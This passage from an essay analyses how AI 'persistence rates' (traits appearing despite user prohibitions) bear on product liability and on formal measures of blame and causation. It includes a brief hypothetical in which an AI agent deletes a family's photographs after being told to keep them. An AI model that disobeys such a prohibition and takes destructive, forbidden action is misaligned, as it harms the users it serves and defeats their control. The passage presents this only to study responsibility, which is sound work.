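| Copyright law, as in GEMA's case | Whether the model contains the work, and how much prompting it takes to bring it out | Little when the prompt asked for the work. More when copied text appears although the user asked for something original |
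| Contract | What the parties promised each other | High if the supplier promised that users could switch the trait off. Otherwise often none |
| Product liability | The safety people can expect, foreseeable use, the manufacturer's control, and the cause of the damage | High if the trait is dangerous and users can be expected to forbid it |

The rate at which an agent disobeys an instruction is most clearly useful in product liability. Suppose a family asks an AI agent to tidy a computer and tells it not to delete any photographs, and the agent deletes them. People will obviously give agents such instructions, so obeying them is part of the safety a user can expect. A test in which the same agent deleted files it had been told to keep in 5% of runs would be good evidence of a defect. The family would still have to show that the agent deleted their photographs, and a record of its actions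 would be more useful for that than any rate.

The test would need realistic prohibitions and the same model version and settings that caused the damage. Otherwise the company could object to it, as Stability did to Getty's captions.

A developer's own tests can also become evidence against it. Stability's internal messages helped Getty prove that early versions produced watermarks and that the company knew. Later messages helped Stability by showing that its staff worked to remove the watermarks before releasing XL.

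## Turning test results into shares of responsibility

Courts have assigned responsibility for AI outputs partly by asking who controlled them, without measuring how much control users had. Persistence rates supply such a measurement, and they suggest an argument for dividing responsibility:

1. People are responsible for outcomes that they could have prevented at reasonable cost.
2. If a trait often appears even when users forbid it, users could not have prevented it by instruction.
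3. Responsibility for the trait therefore shifts from users to those who could have prevented it, usually the developer or the deployer.

The argument is reasonable in outline, but each step needs conditions that a persistence rate cannot supply.

### What counts as reasonable cost

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn the idea of prevention at reasonable cost into a formula. Suppose somebody acts and a bad outcome follows. For each alternative action, let *δ* be how much less likely the outcome would have been, according to what the person believed beforehand. Then

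blameworthiness = *δ* × (*N* − extra cost of the alternative) / *N*

*N* is larger than any of the costs, and an alternative that costs no more than the original action has an extra cost of zero. The person's overall blameworthiness is the highest value for any alternative.

Suppose a designer publishes a picture that plainly shows another company's logo. Replacing the picture would certainly have avoided this, so *δ* = 1. If *N* is 100 and a new picture costs 1, the blameworthiness is 0.99. If the picture is already in a printed catalogue and replacing it costs 80, the blameworthiness falls to 0.20. But setting *N* to 1,000 would raise that 0.20 to 0.92. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the choice of *N* to judgement, so anyone using the formula has to decide what cost is reasonable when they choose *N*.

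An alternative also has to affect the outcome in question. In one of their examples, pulling a lever would probably save one of six people and could not save the other five. Somebody who doesn't pull it is blameworthy to some degree for that one person's death, but not at all for the other five. Similarly, a developer that could have built a better image model is blameworthy for the logo only if the better model would have drawn fewer logos.

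### What users can still do

Users can avoid a trait by telling the model not to produce it, or by discarding outputs that show it and trying again. If the trait appears in a share *p* of outputs and the attempts are independent, a user needs 1/(1 − *p*) attempts on average to get an output without it. That is 1.14 attempts if the trait appears in 12% of outputs despite a prohibition, and 20 attempts if it appears in 95%. Users need more attempts as persistence rises, but they can still get an output without the trait unless it appears every time.

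Discarding outputs prevents harm only if the user can recognise the trait in time. Most people would notice a large logo, but few would recognise a paragraph copied from an obscure novel, and discarding an agent's output can't restore photographs it has already deleted. A high persistence rate is therefore much better evidence that users lacked control in the copying and deletion cases than in the logo case.

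Asking a person to check every output can also create responsibility without much influence. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure the human share of influence as

human share = *H*(*Z* | automation) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *Z* is the final action, and the entropy *H* measures how uncertain that action is. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once everything the automation did is known. If a reviewer always follows the system's recommendation, no uncertainty remains, so the human share is 0. The share is 1 when the reviewer's decisions are unrelated to the automation.

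Douer and Meyer applied this to a simplified weapon system in which a human operator makes the final decision on every target. They found that the human share of responsibility is often low even when people perform major functions. They warn that such people can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame when the system fails. But the measure describes influence rather than whether somebody did their job, so a reviewer who approves every recommendation without looking also scores 0, even though that person may well deserve blame.

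### Who else could have prevented the trait

Developers may also be unable to fix a trait that users could not prevent. Some failures with negation, for example, still have no known reliable remedy. But developers can always delay a product or restrict what it does, so *δ* in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula is above zero. The dispute is then about how much would be lost by withholding a useful product.

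Under the final text of the EU's Product Liability Directive (Council of the EU, 2024), a company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The company's own knowledge doesn't matter, and the defence doesn't cover a known defect that nobody can fix. A published persistence rate would therefore weaken the defence for any developer whose model has the same problem. The Directive's introductory text adds that a manufacturer should remain liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

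The trait may also come from a company other than the developer, such as a deployer that asked for it in the system prompt or a firm that fine-tuned the model. Under the Directive, a firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as the manufacturer of the modified version. A change in the product's risks can make a modification substantial, so an evaluator could help by measuring the persistence rate before and after fine-tuning.

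When several companies are liable for the same damage, the Directive makes them jointly and severally liable, meaning the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. The manufacturer's liability also stays the same if a user's carelessness contributes to somebody else's injury. The victim can therefore receive full compensation before anybody works out shares of responsibility, which matter mainly when the companies divide the cost among themselves.

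### The probability that the request caused the trait

Some traits that users ask for would have appeared anyway. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the probability of necessity as the chance that an outcome would not have happened without a certain event, given that both happened. For an AI output, this is the chance that a trait the user asked for and got would have been absent without the request.

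When the evaluator assigns prompts at random, this probability is at least

(*p*_request − *p*_neutral) / *p*_request

For the invented dash rates of 95% and 40%, the result is (95 − 40)/95, or 58%.

For example, a model might use a dash in 95 of 100 writing tasks if asked, and in 40 if not asked. If a request never prevents a dash, all 40 of those tasks are among the 95, so the other 55 dashes, or 58%, needed the request. If requests sometimes prevent dashes, the five tasks without a dash despite the request could all be among the 40. Then only 35 of the 95 dashes would have appeared anyway, and the other 60, or 63%, needed the request. The probability that a dash written on request needed that request therefore lies between 58% and 63%.

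That condition can fail in real products because a filter such as DALL·E 3's may block a character the user asks for by name.

Courts have often treated a doubling of risk as a test of legal responsibility, according to Tian and Pearl. If the rate with the request is more than twice the rate without it, the formula gives more than 50%, so the request was more likely than not necessary. The dashes pass this test, since 95% is about 2.4 times 40%. A smaller increase doesn't rule this out. With rates of 60% and 40%, for example, the probability of necessity could be anything from 33% to 100%.

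People who choose to make a request may also differ from people an evaluator assigns to make it. Tian and Pearl show how much this can matter with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 people who take the drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who don't, so the formula gives a probability of necessity of only 12.5%. Outside the trial, half of all patients choose the drug. Among 2,000 patients, 2 of the 1,000 users die and 28 of the 1,000 non-users do. At the trial's rate of 14 per 1,000, 28 of the 2,000 would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so the two users who died would have survived without the drug, and their probability of necessity is 100%.

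For the same reason, the 58% may not apply to people who choose to ask for dashes. If most of them are writing dramatic fiction, in which the model uses dashes anyway, their requests made less difference than requests did in the test.

For the argument about control, a more relevant figure is the chance that a prohibition would have removed the dash for a user who didn't mention dashes and got one. By the same formula, this chance is at least (40 − 12)/40, or 70%, which is one minus the persistence ratio. It is exactly 70% only if prohibitions never add the trait, and the evidence on image models suggests that they sometimes do.

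Later work extends the method. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) derives limits for causes with more than two values, which would let evaluators analyse all four kinds of prompt together. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the limits by using incomplete knowledge of how causes are connected.

### Why 58% is not a share of blame

The chances that different causes were necessary can't be read as shares of responsibility, because they can add up to more than 100%. If there is a 58% chance that the user's request was necessary, the other 42% is the chance that the dash would have appeared without the request, and not the developer's share. The chance that the training was necessary is about 100%, because a model that had never learned to use dashes would not have produced one. Neither figure measures whether anyone did something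 wrong.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* proposes a measure that takes account of other causes. A person's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's action decided the outcome. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1.

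Suppose a retailer's system prompt asks for a logo, and the model's weights would have added it anyway. Removing either cause would leave the logo in place, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the logo appears only when both causes are present, each has a degree of 1. These numbers aren't shares either, since the six voters' degrees add up to 6. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Halpern was also working on a version that uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors so that their shares add up to that total.

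In their account, blame also depends on knowledge. It is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what they believed before acting. In a firing squad of ten, one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The person who fires it has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have blame 1/10. A doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for a patient may be responsible for the patient's death but have no blame. A lawyer could reply that the doctor should have known, and a court would have to decide which state of knowledge counts. The same question arises for a developer that never tested whether its model obeys prohibitions.

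People can agree on the probability that an action caused harm and still disagree about how much anyone should pay. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a farmer's insecticide raises the risk of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs $300. If a neighbour catches one, the chance that the spraying caused it is (30 − 20)/30, or one third, which suggests damages of one third of $300, or $100. Under a rule that requires a cause to be more likely than not, the neighbour would get nothing. If the probability were 58%, the neighbour would get about $174 under the proportional rule and the full $300 under the other.

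### Measuring the user's contribution as information

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, ask how much of the information in a text came from the person who prompted it. The less likely a text is, the more information it contains:

*I*(*y*) = −log *p*(*y*)

Here *p*(*y*) is the probability that the model would write the text *y* without any human input. With the human input *x*, the text becomes more likely and its remaining information, *I*(*y* | *x*), is smaller. The human contribution is the proportion by which the information fell:

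human contribution = [*I*(*y*) − *I*(*y* | *x*)] / *I*(*y*)

If a text contains 100 bits of information without the prompt and 20 bits with it, the human contribution is 80%.

Xie and colleagues gave models a complete text to polish, a summary, a title or just a subject. The measured human contribution fell as the input became less informative. It was 92.86% in a real chat where someone asked for an edit, and 16.14% in one where someone asked for creative writing. People compared 1,500 pairs of examples and agreed with the measure about which involved more human contribution in 95.93% of cases. However, the researchers had left out pairs with scores less than 0.1 apart, which removed the hardest comparisons.

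The measure covers a whole text, so it can miss the part in dispute. A user might supply 90% of the information in an article while the model adds the one false sentence that damages someone's reputation. Applying the formula to a single trait, with the neutral prompt as the starting point, avoids this problem but creates another. A dash with a 40% chance of appearing carries 1.32 bits of information, and a request that raises the chance to 95% reduces this to 0.07 bits. The user's contribution is then 94%, although the probability of necessity from the same two rates is 58%. A prohibition that lowers the chance to 12% gives a contribution of −131%, which can't be used as a share because it is negative.

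Xie and colleagues state that information is not the same as creativity and that they are not judging authorship. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, discusses an argument by Porsdam Mann and colleagues that people who use AI help can still be blamed if things go wrong but don't earn matching praise if they go well. If credit and blame do follow different rules, a single contribution score can't measure both.

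### One logo under three prompts

Suppose a customer of the furniture retailer uses its design assistant to make a picture for an advertisement, and the picture shows a sportswear company's logo on a cushion. In tests of the assistant, the rates for this logo were the same as for the dashes. The customer may have asked for the logo, not mentioned it, or forbidden it.

| | Customer asked for the logo | Customer didn't mention it | Customer forbade it |
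|---|---|---|---|
| Rate in tests | 95% | 40% | 12% |
| Probability of causation | 58% to 63% that the logo needed the request | 70% to 100% that a prohibition would have removed it | 0% to 100% that the prohibition itself caused the logo |
| Customer's information contribution | 94% | 0% | −131% |
| Customer's blame for the logo's appearance, given what they knew | High, because they expected the request to work | Low, unless they knew that the assistant often adds logos | Low, because they tried to prevent it |

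All the measures show that the customer contributed most to the logo after asking for it, but they give different amounts. The range in the last column is too wide to be useful. It would shrink to 0% if prohibitions never caused logos, but we can't establish that from the rates alone.

If the customer saw the logo and published the picture anyway, their decision was decisive in all three cases. Their degree of responsibility for the publication is therefore 1, whatever they typed and whatever the retailer and developer contributed to the picture. So the persistence rate matters more for who should answer for the logo's appearance than for who should answer for its publication.

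Test results cannot settle several of the choices involved. Somebody has to decide whether customers should check pictures for logos, and how carefully. A court has to decide whether to judge the developer by what it knew or by what it should have known. A legislature may prefer to make the company with the most money or insurance pay first, even if that company contributed little to the harm, because the victim is then more likely to receive some compensation.

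### How people could misuse the measures

If persistence rates affected liability, developers would have a reason to choose prompts that produce low rates. Rana's study showed that a model breaks a ban on a word far less often when it was unlikely to use the word anyway, so a developer could truthfully report a low rate by testing only such cases. The developer could also pick a detector that misses substitutes, such as short dashes in place of long ones.

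Another weakness of the persistence ratio is that a developer can improve it by making the trait more common. If a new version used dashes in 80% of neutral outputs instead of 40%, and still used them in 12% of outputs when told not to, the ratio would fall from 0.30 to 0.15. Users who forbid dashes would see them as often as before, and everyone else would see them in twice as many outputs.

Disclosure can also shift blame to users. A company might publish a 12% persistence rate and then argue that anyone who used the product accepted the risk. This argument has some force under Chockler and Halpern's definition, since a user who knows the rate has more reason to check the output. But many users won't have read the figure, and publishing it also proves that the company knew the rate. Product liability law limits the argument too, since according to the Council of the EU's text, a warning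 isn't enough to make a defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect.

Counting every persistent trait against a developer would be a dangerous mistake because it would reward developers only for making models obey users. The simplest way to avoid liability would then be to let users switch off everything, including refusals that the developer designed to persist.

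The probability of necessity could have a similar effect. Suppose two models never give instructions for making a poison unless somebody asks. When asked, one gives them 95% of the time and the other 1%. The probability of necessity is 100% for both models (95/95 and 1/1). A rule based on this number would place all the responsibility on the user in both cases, and the developer of the first model would have no reason to add safeguards. For harmful traits, the rate in the request condition therefore has to count separately.

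### What a usable report would state

A report on persistence can help settle a dispute if it gives the parties the facts they need and leaves the legal and moral choices to them. The following list draws on the methods and disputes described so far and is not an existing standard.

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The trait, the detector's rule, and its error rates in each condition | False alarms can look like persistence |
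| The model version, settings, hidden instructions and filters, with results for each layer where possible | The deployer or a fine-tuning company may have added the trait |
| Who chose the prompts, and how closely they resemble ordinary requests | Either side can choose prompts that favour its case |
| All four rates, with counts, refusals and margins of error | Readers can calculate any summary and notice a misleading one |
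| Results for each wording and type of request, including the worst | An average can hide a complete failure |
| The easiest remedy available to an ordinary user, with its success rate on new outputs | It shows what prevention would have cost the user |
| Whether users can notice the trait before it does harm | Discarding the output is otherwise no remedy |
| Whether anyone intended the trait, and who can switch it off | A safety boundary should persist |
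| When the developer and deployer learned of the trait, and what they tried | Blame depends on knowledge and on the available alternatives |

For the logo, the main finding might read: "The assistant drew the logo in 12% of 2,000 pictures when told not to. With the best wording, this fell to 3% in a repeat test. Customers can see the logo before they publish. Removing the retailer's system prompt made no difference." These invented results would point to the image model as the source and show that customers had an easy way to avoid most of the logos.

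Even a complete set of rates can't establish what caused the logo in one picture. To find the cause, the company would need to keep the full input, including any hidden instructions, along with the model version and the random seed. If the software can reproduce the original picture exactly, an engineer can remove the customer's request, run the model again with the same seed and see whether the logo is still there.
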